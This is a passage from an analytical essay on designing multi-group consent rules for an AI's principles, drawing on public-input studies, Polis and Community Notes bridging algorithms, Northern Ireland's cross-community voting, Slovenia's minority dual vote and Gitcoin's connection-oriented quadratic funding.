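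Support for individual clauses ranged from 63 to 95 percent. Almost everyone agreed that an AI should suggest consulting a medical professional about vaccines, while only 64 percent supported the clause on what to do when there is no medical consensus. The researchers published each segment's support only for each policy as a whole, so a segment could have opposed one of the less popular clauses while accepting the package. Those clauses may have benefited from being packaged, as in the earlier example of three factions, where a package could pass even though its separate parts would fail.

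Expert advice did not always help a clause win votes. Doctors who read the medical draft asked for a ranking of sources, from the guidelines of medical societies down to individual doctors' opinions. The researchers added one, and only 64 percent of the final panel supported it, the second-lowest figure for any clause in that policy. A similar ranking in the vaccine policy got 73 percent. If every group had to consent to each clause, technical improvements like this could be among the first to fail.

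The researchers asked the final panels whether they supported each policy before and after evaluating its clauses one by one. Support was higher the second time in every case. A company could therefore turn a narrow refusal into consent by waiting to ask until people had studied the text. That may be the better time to ask, but a consent rule should set the timing in advance.

### The division that mattered most

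The panels differed from the US population. About half of the participants had only a high school education, compared with 28 percent of the population. Around 40 percent had no religion, compared with 24 percent, and only 7 percent were Hispanic, compared with 19 percent. Participants were also much more enthusiastic about AI, and this enthusiasm was closely related to how they voted. The next table compares the final panel on medical advice with a national survey by the Pew Research Center.

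| Feeling about AI | Americans (Pew, 2023) | Panel | Support the policy | Unsure | Do not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly excited | 10% | 31% | 87% | 8% | 5% |
| Both equally | 36% | 43% | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Mostly concerned | 52% | 26% | 54% | 19% | 27% |

Konya and colleagues used these figures to warn that true support could be as much as 10 percent lower than they measured. Weighting the three groups by their shares in Pew's survey does lower support from 75 percent to about 66 percent.

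If feeling about AI had been a seventh partition, the lowest score on medical advice would have been 54 percent instead of 70. Adding that one partition would have lowered the minimum by 16 points, while adding the other five to party had lowered it by two. With a two-thirds threshold, all 19 original segments would have consented to the policy, but people who were more concerned than excited about AI, about half of the country, would not have.

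A single question about AI revealed a disagreement that six standard demographic divisions did not. Demographic categories are convenient because survey firms already collect them, but a company that relies on them could get consent from every listed group without learning that half of the public is much less sure.

Counting by segment corrects one effect of a skewed panel. Concerned people were underrepresented, which raised the overall figure, but the 54 percent support among them doesn't depend on their share of the panel. The correction works only for groups that the researchers count separately, so an unbalanced mix of people within a segment can still distort its score. For example, the panel's enthusiasm about AI may have raised support among women, Republicans and every other segment in the study.

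The last two columns show that about half of the quarter of the panel that did not support the medical policy were unsure. Even among the concerned, twice as many people supported the policy as rejected it. An "unsure" answer works as a refusal if consent requires more than a set share of the whole group to say yes, but it has no effect if consent only requires more yes votes than no votes. With a two-thirds threshold, the concerned group refuses if everyone is counted, because only 54 percent said yes. If only the 81 percent who expressed a view are counted, the group is right at the threshold, because 54 is two-thirds of 81.

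The researchers also had to combine some small groups to keep at least 100 people in each segment. In the final panel on wars and conflicts, about 2 percent of participants were Jewish, 1 percent were Muslim and 1 percent were Hindu. The study put them in a single segment with people of other non-Christian religions, and this segment had the lowest support for the policy, at 75 percent. Readers can't tell from that figure whether Jewish and Muslim participants agreed with each other about how an AI should discuss a war.

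### Why the lowest score is usually too low

Splitting a segment would reveal more about small groups but make the results less reliable. Any sample differs a little from the population it represents. The lowest figure among many samples tends to be one that came out low by chance, so it understates support.

Suppose the true level of support is 75 percent in each of 19 groups, and a company takes a separate random sample of 100 people from each. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in one sample, is

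√(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.043,

or about 4.3 percentage points. The lowest of 19 independent results is on average about 1.84 standard errors below the true value. The expected minimum is therefore

0.75 − 1.84 × 0.043 ≈ 0.67.

Even though all 19 groups were equally satisfied, the lowest score in a report would be about 67 percent, and a reader might conclude that one group was noticeably less satisfied than the rest.

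Larger segments reduce this error. White participants made up about two-thirds of the panels in the 2023 study, so chance variation in their support was less than 2 points. The expected minimum rises to roughly 70 percent when the calculation is repeated with the approximate sizes of the study's segments.

Overlap reduces the error a little more. A person who belongs to six segments affects all six scores, so if the panel happens to include too many critics, several scores fall together. This leaves fewer independent chances for one score to come out unusually low.

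The 70 percent support the researchers found for medical advice is therefore about what they could expect if every segment's true support were 75 percent. Some differences were still too large to attribute to chance. The medical policy was supported by 80 percent of men and 70 percent of women, with almost 500 people in each group, and that gap is more than three times its standard error. On vaccines, 87 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans were in favor. The minimum alone can't distinguish a real objection from chance, so a company would have to look at each group's size and compare the group with the others.

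Sampling error matters little when the threshold is far from the true level of support. If true support is 75 percent, a sample of 100 will almost never show support below half. But if the threshold is two-thirds, each sample has nearly a 3 percent chance of falling short, and the chance that at least one of 19 independent samples falls short is about 40 percent.

Sampling 400 people in each group would cut that chance to well under 1 percent. This would take 7,600 people if no one belonged to more than one group, and fewer otherwise. The 2023 study spent about $10,000 on 1,500 people, so a large AI company could afford the larger sample. Small communities would be harder to sample, because a company might not find 400 willing members of a religious minority at any reasonable price.

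### When votes define the groups

A company can group people by how they vote instead of by demographic category. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a project by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, did this with about 1,000 Americans. They proposed rules for an AI model and voted on one another's proposals on Polis, an open-source platform that places people with similar voting records in the same opinion group. Polis found two groups, and Anthropic then trained a model on a constitution written from the statements that both groups tended to accept.

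This was one partition with two groups, compared with six partitions and 19 segments in the other 2023 study. Polis scores statements by what its developers call group-informed consensus. For a statement c, the formula is

C(c) = ∏ over all groups g of (1 + A₉) / (2 + V₉),

where A₉ is the number of people in group g who agreed with the statement, and V₉ is the number who voted on it, including those who passed. Each fraction estimates the chance that a member of the group agrees, and the score multiplies these estimates together.

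The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate toward one-half when few people have voted. If 9 out of 10 people agree, the fraction is 10/12, or 0.83. If 90 out of 100 agree, it is 91/102, or 0.89. This keeps a handful of votes from producing an extreme score, but it may also make a small, nearly unanimous group look less certain than it is.

Multiplying the groups' estimates can rank statements differently from taking the lowest one. With many voters, a statement with 90 percent support in one group and 50 percent in the other scores about 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while one with 65 percent in each scores about 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42. Polis would rank the first statement higher, because strong support in one group partly makes up for weak support in the other. Taking the lowest estimate would rank the second higher, and a concurrence rule that requires more than half of each group would pass only the second.

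The difference grows if a company uses several partitions, because the product counts a division twice when two partitions split people the same way. Suppose one statement has 90 and 50 percent support in two nations and 70 percent in each of two camps. Another has 70 percent in each nation and 90 and 50 percent in the camps. Multiplying the four figures gives about 0.22 for both statements. If the company adds language as a third partition, and each nation has its own language, the first statement's product falls to 0.099 and the second's to 0.108. The second now ranks higher only because the national division counts twice. The added partition doesn't change the lowest score, which is 50 percent for both statements.

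Grouping people by their votes can reveal disagreements that demographic categories miss, and nobody has to decide beforehand which identities count. It could, for instance, have separated people who were excited about AI from people who feared it, if they had voted differently on enough statements. But a small minority that disagrees with everyone else on only a few statements will probably not get its own group. If its members are spread across two large opinion groups, both groups can accept a rule that nearly all of the minority opposes, just as two nations could both override the speakers of a minority language.

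The groups also depend on which statements people voted on. A new set of statements could produce different groups, so nobody could be sure of being in the same group the next time the company proposed an amendment. Such a group would find a veto hard to use, since its members have no name for themselves and might not know who the others are.

### One axis of disagreement

Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X, replaces groups with positions on a scale. Contributors write notes that add context to posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful or not. X shows a note publicly if it appeals to people who usually disagree. The basic formula predicts the rating that person p will give to note s:

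predicted rating = μ + iₚ + iₛ + fₚ × fₛ.

The first term, μ, is the general tendency of all contributors to rate notes as helpful, and iₚ is the tendency of this particular person. The product fₚ × fₛ accounts for viewpoint. It is positive if the person and the note are on the same side of the main disagreement, and negative if they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, iₛ, is the note's appeal regardless of side, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

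For example, we can leave out the first two terms and suppose that four-fifths of contributors have a position of +1 and the rest have −1. A note with iₛ = 0.5 and no slant has a predicted rating of 0.5 from everyone. A second note has iₛ = 0.2 and a slant of 0.6, so its predicted rating is 0.8 from the larger side and −0.4 from the smaller one. The second note has the higher average, 0.56, because most contributors are on the side that likes it. But X would favor the first note because its iₛ is higher.

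The formula protects the smaller side of one disagreement, which the algorithm finds by looking for the scale that best explains past ratings. It doesn't protect people who differ from the rest in some other way. Suppose a religious minority makes up 10 percent of contributors on each side, and a note insults its beliefs. The minority rates the note −1 and everyone else rates it +1. The average is 0.8 on both sides, so the algorithm finds no slant, treats the minority's objection as random variation, and gives the note an iₛ of about 0.8, well above that of the first note in the example.

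X also runs separate models for some groups of contributors, including smaller non-English-speaking communities. Each model fits the formula to its own community's ratings and estimates a single main disagreement, so the one in Japan, say, need not be the one that divides Americans. This differs from a multi-partition rule because a note doesn't have to win support in several communities.

### A warning about divided societies

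Meta built its own version of Community Notes from X's published code. It asked its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, where outside the United States it would be unwise to use the system. The Board published its answer on March 26, 2026, according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*. Its *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* recommends "extreme caution" in countries where the divisions that lead to political violence do not fit on a single scale.

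The algorithm may find the wrong disagreement. Meta told the Board that it judges differences in viewpoint entirely from how contributors rated earlier notes, with no information about their politics. An expert gave the example of a country with a well-known split between liberals and conservatives, where contributors happen to rate notes according to whether they support a certain soccer star. The algorithm would then favor notes that both his fans and his critics rate highly, and a note could pass without support from one side of the country's politics.

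The other danger is that two groups that usually oppose each other may both dislike a third. The Oversight Board warns that shared prejudice can serve as the "bridge", so a hostile note about a minority gets published because it appeals to both main sides. The risk is greater if few members of the minority have internet access or are contributors. A group of South Asian organizations gave the Board some evidence that majorities had dominated Community Notes on X in India, where religion, caste, language and ethnicity overlap. The Board thought the danger plausible enough for Meta to assess carefully, but did not know how widely the example applied.

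Some experts defended the single scale to the Board, saying the algorithm was meant to find limited areas of agreement, which could be useful even if it ignored many of a society's divisions. This is a fair defense of a system that adds information to posts, since a post stays online even if its note is missing or mistaken. The same defense would be weaker for a rule about an AI's principles, because a change that wrongly appeared to have everyone's support would affect every user's answers.

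Experts on bridging algorithms also told the Board that nothing technical prevents an algorithm from taking several divisions into account at once. The note factor in the formula can be a list of numbers instead of one, giving the note's position on each of several scales. In the example of the religious minority, a second scale could separate its members from everyone else, and the insulting note would then show a strong slant on that scale.

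Requiring agreement on more than one scale would probably reduce the number of notes published. Even with one scale, contributors rarely agree enough for a note to appear. According to research cited by the Oversight Board, X published 8.3 percent of the notes that contributors proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, and Meta reported a figure of about 6 percent in September 2025. Another study found that between 5 and 20 percent of raters could suppress a helpful note by coordinating against it. A small group can therefore block a note even though no group has a formal veto, and requiring agreement on more scales could give it more ways to do so.

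The Board advised Meta to begin in places similar to those where it already had data, and to ask local experts whether the algorithm could detect the divisions that mattered. It did not recommend excluding divided countries permanently. On a page updated on June 5, 2026, Meta described its response as "implementing in part". It said it would consider the Board's criteria as it expanded, but did not commit to modeling more than one division.

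### Accepting either of two tests

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that used both kinds of score, the minimum across chosen groups and the single learned scale. More than 100 people from civil society took part between April and July 2024, during the war that followed the attacks of October 7, 2023. They were Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza.

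Each of these three groups first held its own dialogue, because the organizers thought people needed to build some trust before working together. Then all three groups met in a fourth dialogue. As in the 2023 study, participants wrote statements and voted on them, and software predicted the votes they had not cast. A language model combined the most widely accepted statements into clearer ones, keeping the participants' wording where it could. Experts reviewed the results, and the participants took a final vote.

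The organizers expected unequal numbers from each side and did not want to turn anyone away to balance the numbers. Taking the lowest level of agreement in any group helped, because a side with 20 participants affects the minimum as much as a side with 60. It also gave people some assurance that the other side could not win by bringing more supporters.

But using the lowest score becomes a problem when there are many groups. Konya and colleagues warned that if they also divided people by age, gender, religiosity and so on, a statement that both Israelis and Palestinians accepted could fail because one small subgroup appeared to dislike it, perhaps only because the software had predicted that subgroup's votes incorrectly. They did not measure how often this happened, but it would be expected with small samples, and with about 100 participants some subgroups must have been very small.

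Their solution was to accept a statement if it passed either of two tests. The first required its lowest agreement across the demographic groups to exceed a threshold. The second used the formula from Community Notes to place each statement on a graph, with its slant f on one axis and its general appeal i on the other, and required it to be close enough to the point where f = 0 and i = 2. The distance is

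√(f² + (i − 2)²).

This test rewards general appeal and penalizes slant, but a slightly slanted statement can still do better than a neutral one if its appeal is high enough. For example, a statement with a slant of 0.5 and an appeal of 1 is about 1.12 from the target, closer than one with no slant and an appeal of 0.8, which is 1.2 away.

Accepting either test makes it easier for a statement to go forward, unlike adding a partition. It also removes the veto that each demographic group would have under the first test alone. If only young people fall below the threshold, the statement can still pass the second test, whether they really object or the prediction about them was wrong. The researchers could more easily accept the risk of overriding a real objection because they were choosing material for a draft, and every participant would vote on the final wording.

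The final statements included five addressed to world leaders and five to people in the region. At least 84 percent of the participants on each side supported every one of these statements. This is strong agreement for people on opposite sides of a war, although all of them already worked for peace and did not represent Israelis and Palestinians in general. The 84 percent figure applies to each side, so the final vote protected each side from being overruled by the other, but support could have been much lower within some age or religious group.

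## How should a person who belongs to several groups be counted?

A multi-partition rule counts each person's ballot once in every partition, but one ballot changes the percentage of support more in a small group than in a large one. When one person changes her vote from no to yes, support rises by 0.2 percentage points in a group of 500 and by 2 points in a group of 50.

### Equal votes, unequal influence

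If half of a group can block a proposal, each member of a 50-person group has ten times as large a share of a veto as a member of a 500-person group.

Voting theorists often measure a person's influence by the chance that their vote decides the result when other people's votes are coin tosses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people belong to a language community whose members' votes are coin tosses, and all the other groups are large and sure to consent. Each of the 50 then has about an 11 percent chance of deciding whether the proposal passes. The other 950 have no chance, because their groups will consent however any one of them votes.

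Suppose a religious community also has 50 undecided members, and just one person belongs to both communities. Let c be the 11 percent chance that one vote decides whether a community consents. Someone in only one community decides the proposal if her own community is otherwise evenly balanced and the other one consents. The probability is very close to c × (1 − c) / 2, or about 5 percent. (The shared member's vote links the two results slightly, so the formula is not exact.) For the person in both communities, the probability is c × (1 − c), or about 10 percent. She has almost twice as much influence, although she cast one ballot and each partition counted it once.

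This advantage would disappear if the same 50 people made up both communities, because the two would then be fully aligned.

These figures assume that people vote by coin toss, so they describe the rule and not the power of any actual minority. The rule is meant to create some inequality, since a community of 50 would hardly need a veto if a headcount already protected it. The extra influence of the person in both communities is harder to defend. She has it because the company chose to ask about both language and religion. A deaf member of the same language community gets no such extra influence unless the company also asks about disability. Setting a minimum number of objectors, as the EU does by requiring four states, would reduce the advantage of small groups, but it would also weaken their protection.

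### People who fit two groups, or none

So far we have assumed that everyone belongs to exactly one group in each partition. But dual nationals and people from mixed families can fit two groups, and some people fit none. A company could make each of these people choose one group, count them fully in every group they belong to, split their vote into fractions that add up to one, or put them in a separate "other" group.

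How people who belong to several groups are counted can change the result. Suppose 480 people belong only to nation A, 480 belong only to nation B, and 40 belong to both. In the first group 250 people support a proposal, as do 230 in the second and all 40 dual nationals. Each nation consents if more than half of its votes are yes.

| How the 40 dual nationals count | Support in nation A | Support in nation B | Result |
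|---|---|---|---|
| All choose nation A | 55.8% | 47.9% | Fails |
| All choose nation B | 52.1% | 51.9% | Passes |
| Fully in both nations | 55.8% | 51.9% | Passes |
| Half a vote in each nation | 54.0% | 50.0% | Fails |
| In a separate group of "others" | 52.1% | 47.9% | Fails |

The same 520 people support the proposal in every row. A company could count its votes in all of these ways, and if the results agreed, the choice of method would not matter. When the results disagree, as they do here, the company needs to have chosen a method before the vote. Otherwise, it could pick the result it liked.

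### Choosing a group in Northern Ireland

The second row of the table shows what happens if people choose the group where their votes are most useful. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly did this in November 2001.

Each member of the Northern Ireland Assembly designates as a nationalist, a unionist or "other". Nationalists generally want a united Ireland, and unionists want to stay in the United Kingdom. For important decisions, the *Northern Ireland Act 1998* requires cross-community support. A proposal can win this support in two ways. Parallel consent requires a majority of all the members voting, a majority of the nationalists and a majority of the unionists. The other way requires 60 percent of all the members voting but only 40 percent of each bloc.

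The Assembly was electing a First Minister and a Deputy First Minister as a pair, and the vote could pass only by parallel consent. The candidates were David Trimble, the leader of the Ulster Unionist Party, and Mark Durkan of the nationalist Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP). Trimble could not count on a majority of unionists, many of whom opposed sharing power with Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army.

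On November 2, the Assembly changed its rules to let members switch designation immediately. The Women's Coalition, which drew on both communities, had two members, Jane Morrice and Monica McWilliams, both designated as "other". Morrice switched to unionist and McWilliams to nationalist, but Trimble and Durkan still fell one unionist vote short (Northern Ireland Assembly, 2001). Four days later, after another rule change, three members of the Alliance Party, which also appeals to both communities, switched from other to unionist. The Assembly then voted again.

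| Votes in favor | November 2 | November 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All members | 72 of 102 (70.6%) | 70 of 99 (70.7%) |
| Nationalists | 38 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Unionists | 29 of 59 (49.2%) | 31 of 60 (51.7%) |
| Others | 5 of 5 | 1 of 1 |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

Trimble and Durkan won the second vote with two fewer supporters than in the first. Without the three switches, only 28 of 57 unionists would have supported them, and they would have lost again.

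The rule changes that made the switches possible needed only the easier test. Unionist support for them was 46.4 percent on November 2 and 49.1 percent on November 6, above the 40 percent threshold but short of a majority. So a majority of unionists could veto the election but not a change in who counted as unionist. A company that requires strict consent for amendments would leave the same gap if the groups could be redefined by a weaker vote or by its own staff.

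Peter Robinson of the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) argued that the safeguard was meant to ensure that both unionists and nationalists were content, and that people were switching to get around it. The vote supports his argument, since 29 of the 57 members designated unionist that morning, just over half, voted no. McWilliams reasonably replied that either designation was legitimate because her party had nationalist, unionist and other members. Alliance's leader, David Ford, blamed a voting system that let one or two unionists defeat a proposal with over 70 percent support.

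Robinson proposed that a switch should need the approval of a majority of those already in the designation. The Assembly rejected this by 70 votes to 29. The rule would probably have stopped the Alliance members, since most existing unionists opposed the purpose of their switch. But it would also have let the current majority of a group keep out anyone likely to vote against it, including people with a good claim to belong.

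Since 2007, the law has let Assembly members change designation during a term only if they change, leave or join a party. They can still choose a designation tactically when a new Assembly begins. FactCheckNI's *Could the UUP and SDLP change their designations* confirmed that if all the Ulster Unionist and SDLP members had designated as others, Alliance could have nominated the deputy First Minister instead of the DUP.

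### How much is an "other" vote worth?

The members who switched had a reason beyond helping Trimble. Under the cross-community tests, the votes of members designated "other" count toward the overall total, but no test depends on their votes alone.

Suppose an assembly has 36 unionists, 36 nationalists and 18 others, and everyone votes. Under parallel consent, 18 unionists or 18 nationalists can block any proposal, because the remaining 18 members of their bloc are not a majority of it. But if 23 unionists and 23 nationalists are in favor, the proposal has 46 of 90 votes and passes even if all 18 others oppose it. The others have influence only when the two blocs are closely divided. If just 19 members of each bloc are in favor, for example, the proposal has 38 votes and needs eight of the others to pass.

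This could discourage people from voting for parties outside the two blocs. Agarin and Jarrett (2023), in *Making Representative Politics Work*, cite an earlier argument that voters have an incentive to choose unionists or nationalists because those representatives are more likely to be decisive. The Alliance Party makes the same complaint in *Time to Get Rid of Sectional ‘Designations’* and warns that the system would lose legitimacy if cross-community parties grew.

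They did grow, and Alliance became the third-largest party in 2022 with 17 seats, so the incentive cannot be overwhelming. *Beyond Green and Orange* (Slugger O'Toole, 2026) reports a survey finding that about 30 percent of the electorate are now neither unionist nor nationalist, a category that covered a few exceptions in 2001. These voters come from Catholic and Protestant backgrounds in similar numbers.

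Alliance obtained a review of the voting rules in exchange for switching designation, but the review left the rules unchanged, The Irish Times' *Alliance to keep trying to change vote system* reports. Several parties now want reform. Sinn Féin proposed in 2026 to look at the weight of the others' votes while keeping the core designations. Slugger O'Toole's *Sinn Fein now say they want to liberate the Assembly* (2026) raises the questions of whether this would give the others a veto and how that would work. The SDLP wants to rely less on designation in the longer term (4ni's *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate* (2026)), and Alliance wants to replace it with a larger overall majority.

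Giving the others a veto would end their formal disadvantage, but it would treat them as a community when they may have nothing in common except not fitting the other two. The problem would be worse in a worldwide consultation about an AI's principles. A group of "other religions" could contain Sikhs, Jains and Zoroastrians, and the largest of them could consent on behalf of the rest. Without a veto, people in the group would have less protection than everyone else, though they would still have a vote and would not face the bar on holding office that Bosnia applies to its Others.

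### Slovenia's second vote

Slovenia lets members of its Italian and Hungarian minorities vote twice, once for their own community's deputy and once in the general election with everyone else. Each minority has one of the 90 seats in the National Assembly. The Venice Commission's *Report on Dual Voting For Persons Belonging to National Minorities*, adopted in 2008, describes Slovenia as the only country with such an arrangement.

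An objection to the double vote is that some citizens get two votes and most get one. Slovenia's constitutional court considered this in 1998 and, by the Commission's account, found the double vote compatible with the principle of equality because treaties with Italy and Hungary provided for it. A treaty can explain why a state has to keep a promise to a minority, but it doesn't show that the promise treats other voters equally.

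The Venice Commission based its view on proportionality. According to an election handbook quoted by the Carter Center, the Commission accepts a double vote only if no less intrusive measure can achieve the aim, the arrangement is transitional, and the minority is small. The Commission also recommended reviewing any double vote periodically so that it stays temporary. Slovenia meets the condition about size but not the one about time, because its constitution always entitles the two communities to their deputies.

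There is a case for making the second vote permanent if it exists because a community is too small to win a seat, since that reason will last as long as the community stays small. A temporary second vote makes more sense when the disadvantage is likely to fade, for example because the majority gradually becomes more willing to vote for minority candidates.

The second vote elects a representative and does not block anything by itself. But Article 64 of Slovenia's constitution requires the two communities' representatives to consent to any law that exclusively concerns their communities' rights and status. The voters who elect them therefore have an indirect veto on such laws as well as an ordinary vote on everything else.

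Under a consent rule, counting people fully in each of their groups has a similar effect within a single partition. Each of the 40 dual nationals in the table has a full vote in two nations, while everyone else has a full vote in one. This recognizes that both nations' decisions affect dual nationals, but it also means that if all 40 oppose a proposal, they can push two nations toward refusing it.

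The Commission's condition about size is a sensible test for that. If 40 people in 1,000 count twice and the rest are split evenly between the two nations, those 40 are 8 percent of each nation's voters. If 400 count twice, they are 57 percent of each nation's voters and could decide for both, so the two vetoes would work like one.

### Splitting a vote between groups

The third treatment gives each person one vote in total. The fullest example comes from Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that supports open-source software and other public goods. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, describe a method called Connection-Oriented Quadratic Funding, or CO-QF. (This is Joel Miller, not the Nicholas Miller who studied crossing majorities.)

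CO-QF modifies an earlier method, quadratic funding, which adds a subsidy to people's donations. If the donations to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

Under quadratic funding, a project that gets $9 from a single donor receives $9 and no subsidy. A project that gets $1 from each of nine donors receives $81, of which $72 is subsidy. The method rewards projects that many people support. But Gitcoin has a limited pool of money for subsidies, and a project with a loyal network could take most of it. Six of the eight people Miller and colleagues interviewed said quadratic funding favored the most popular projects too much.

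CO-QF looks for agreement between groups instead of individuals. It works out a project's subsidy in four steps:

1. Each donor gets a weight for every group she belongs to, and her weights sum to one.
2. For each pair of groups, the algorithm sets aside anyone who belongs to both.
3. It multiplies each remaining donation by the donor's weight in her group and adds up the results on each side.
4. It multiplies the two sums, takes the square root, and adds the answer to the subsidy.

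The algorithm counts each pair twice, once in each order. Gitcoin then scales all the subsidies to fit the money available.

Suppose Ada belongs only to group G, Ben belongs only to group H, and Cleo belongs to both with a weight of one-half in each. All three give $4. For this pair of groups, Ada's side and Ben's side each have 4. The square root of 4 × 4 is 4, and counting the pair twice gives a subsidy of 8. Cleo adds nothing, and would add nothing even if she gave $100. If Ada had not donated, the subsidy would be zero even though Ben and Cleo both supported the project.

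Under ordinary quadratic funding, the three donors would produce a subsidy of (2 + 2 + 2)² − 12 = 24. Without Cleo, the subsidy would be (2 + 2)² − 8 = 8, which equals the CO-QF subsidy with her included.

Cleo does count when the algorithm compares one of her groups with a group she isn't in. If Dan, who belongs only to group K, also gives $4, the pair G and K has 4 + 2 = 6 on one side and 4 on the other. The pair H and K has the same figures. The total subsidy is

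2 × (√16 + √24 + √24) ≈ 27.6.

Without Cleo it would be 24, so her $4 adds about 3.6. Dan's $4 adds about 19.6. People with mixed membership can therefore count for much less than people who belong to one group, even though each person's weights sum to one.

Cleo's donation is discounted because it is weaker evidence that G and H agree. If she is close to people in both groups, she may be donating for their sake. That is a sensible reason to discount her money when the aim is to find projects with broad appeal, but a poor reason to discount her consent. A change to how an AI model discusses relations between two religions could affect someone with a parent from each at least as much as anyone else.

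### How well did it work?

Gitcoin has run 38 funding rounds since CO-QF became available in late 2023. Their managers could choose the funding method, and 32 rounds used CO-QF or a blend of it with ordinary quadratic funding. Those 32 rounds distributed around $4 million of the $4.5 million total.

All eight interviewees, who were volunteer round managers, thought CO-QF distributed money better. Half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, because a donation no longer guaranteed a larger subsidy. One complained that donors who independently reached the same conclusion after watching projects perform well over several rounds "start getting penalized".

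That complaint follows from how Gitcoin defined its groups. It had little information about donors, so it treated each project as a group, made each donor a member of the groups for the projects they had funded, and weighted each membership by the share of their donations that went to that project. Two people with the same good judgment would be put in the same groups, as would two friends promoting each other's work. A company that sorted people into opinion camps by their votes would have similar trouble telling independent agreement from coordination.

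The adoption figures are good evidence that round managers found CO-QF useful, but the managers chose it partly to deal with fraud and aggressive marketing. The researchers did not interview ordinary donors or projects that lost money under CO-QF. One researcher also worked part-time at Gitcoin while designing it, although all the interviewees were from outside the company.

Miller and colleagues also ran simulations in which CO-QF came closer than quadratic funding to the maximum social welfare, which they defined as everyone's total benefit minus the cost of the funding. They split the 25 simulated people into five groups of five, with nobody in two groups, so the simulations tested rewarding agreement across groups but not the treatment of people like Cleo.

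### From money to consent

CO-QF divides money, so using it to decide consent would extend its use. Miller and colleagues suggest one step in that direction, which is to combine it with quadratic voting, where people spend a budget of "voice credits" and v credits buy √v votes. An issue's vote total is the square root of what quadratic funding would pay if the credits were dollars, so they propose using the square root of the CO-QF amount instead.

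This would favor proposals with support in several groups but would not give any group a veto. If Ada and Ben spend credits on a proposal and Dan spends none, the pair G and H still produces a positive score. Under a concurrence rule, Dan's group would block the proposal.

A concurrence rule could still use the weights by measuring a group's support as the total weight of the members who vote yes, divided by the total weight of all its members. The table shows this in the row where dual nationals have half a vote in each nation. If the company also left out people who belong to both nations, each nation would have the same support as in the row with "others".

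Splitting each person's vote between their groups does not correct for differences in group size. Suppose people are grouped by nation and by language, and everyone has half a vote in each. A community of 50 people then has a total weight of 25, and one member's half-vote is still 2 percent of that total. Weights change a group's result only when they differ among its members.

Splitting a person's vote among their groups can work against people who belong to the most groups. Suppose a company lets people list any number of communities and splits their votes evenly. In a religious community of 50, 49 members list only that community and one lists three others as well. Her quarter-vote moves the community's support by about half a percentage point, while each of the other members' votes moves it by about 2. She has the same total weight as they do, but she has the least influence in a community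 that may matter to her just as much as it does to them.

### Who decides where a person belongs?

Equal weights are easy to administer but often wrong. Someone who left a country as a baby and someone who moved away last year may both hold its passport, but few people would say they belong to it equally. People could set their own weights, since they know their own lives best. But the 40 dual nationals could then put their whole vote in nation B and turn a defeat into a win, as they could when they had to choose one nation. The company could set the weights instead, but it may have an interest in whether the proposal passes.

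Gitcoin inferred its weights from behavior and still had to deal with people trying to game them. It considered grouping donors by the exact combination of projects they funded, with 1,024 possible combinations for ten projects. It dropped the idea because friends who wanted to support the same project could each add a small donation to a different set of other projects and appear to belong to different groups. People can game any rule based on very fine groups in this way whenever they can easily change their group.

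People are most tempted to claim membership in small groups, where fewer newcomers can change the result. Suppose 60 percent of a group supports a proposal and outside opponents want to block it by joining. They need ten newcomers to create a 30 to 30 tie in a group of 50, but 100 to create a tie in a group of 500. Newcomers can also force a group to consent. If all 50 members of a community object, 51 outsiders who register as members can outvote them.

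Splitting a person's vote among her groups discourages her from claiming extra groups more than counting her fully in each does, because each new group reduces her weight in the others. But that loss doesn't matter if those other groups are certain to consent or refuse regardless of her vote. Miller and colleagues leave open how to get people to report their groups truthfully when they can freely choose which groups they belong to.

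Claims to belong to a group can be difficult or risky to check. A passport can prove nationality, but no document proves that someone holds an opinion or a faith, and a company that asked for evidence of religion or ethnicity would collect information that could endanger people. Community leaders could vouch for members, but they might refuse to vouch for dissenters, as unionists could have done under Robinson's amendment.

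An easier precaution is to have people register their groups before anyone knows what the next proposal will be, and to allow no changes until after the vote. This would have prevented the switches of November 2001. It would not stop someone from registering in a small group in the hope of using its veto one day, and a person who converts or moves to a new country would have to wait for the next registration to be counted in her new community.

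## Can every group consent while people at an intersection are overruled?

They can, even if everyone at the intersection objects. In the crossing society, camp X's 250 members in nation A could have blocked proposal Q if they had all opposed it, because they were half of the nation. But most intersections are a smaller part of the groups that contain them. Suppose the 1,000 people and their votes look like this instead:

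| Group | Members | Yes votes | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation A, camp X | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Nation A, camp Y | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Nation B, camp X | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Nation B, camp Y | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Nation A | 500 | 320 | 64% |
| Nation B | 500 | 370 | 74% |
| Camp X | 500 | 320 | 64% |
| Camp Y | 500 | 370 | 74% |

Both nations and both camps consent, so the proposal passes even though none of the 100 people in both nation A and camp X voted for it. All of nation A's yes votes come from its members in camp Y, and all of camp X's yes votes come from its members in nation B.

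The 100 objectors lose because they are a small minority in both of their groups. Let s be an intersection's share of a group, r the support among the rest of the group, and t the share of yes votes that the group has to exceed. If everyone in the intersection votes no, the group still consents when

(1 − s) × r > t.

Here s is 0.2 in both nation A and camp X. With a threshold of half, support among each group's other members must be above 62.5 percent, and it is 80 percent. With a threshold of two-thirds, it would have to be above 83 percent, so both groups would refuse. If everyone at an intersection opposes a proposal, they can always block it if they make up at least 1 − t of any group they belong to. At a threshold of half, a proposal can still pass against the united opposition of as many as 249 people who share a nation and a camp, almost a quarter of the population.

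People with an unusual combination of memberships are the easiest to overrule. The more closely two partitions align, the smaller the minority these people form in each of their groups, as with the Serbs who live in Bosnia's Federation. Adding partitions also shrinks intersections. If three partitions each split 1,000 people in half and together form eight equal intersections, each intersection has 125 people, only a quarter of each 500-person group that contains it.

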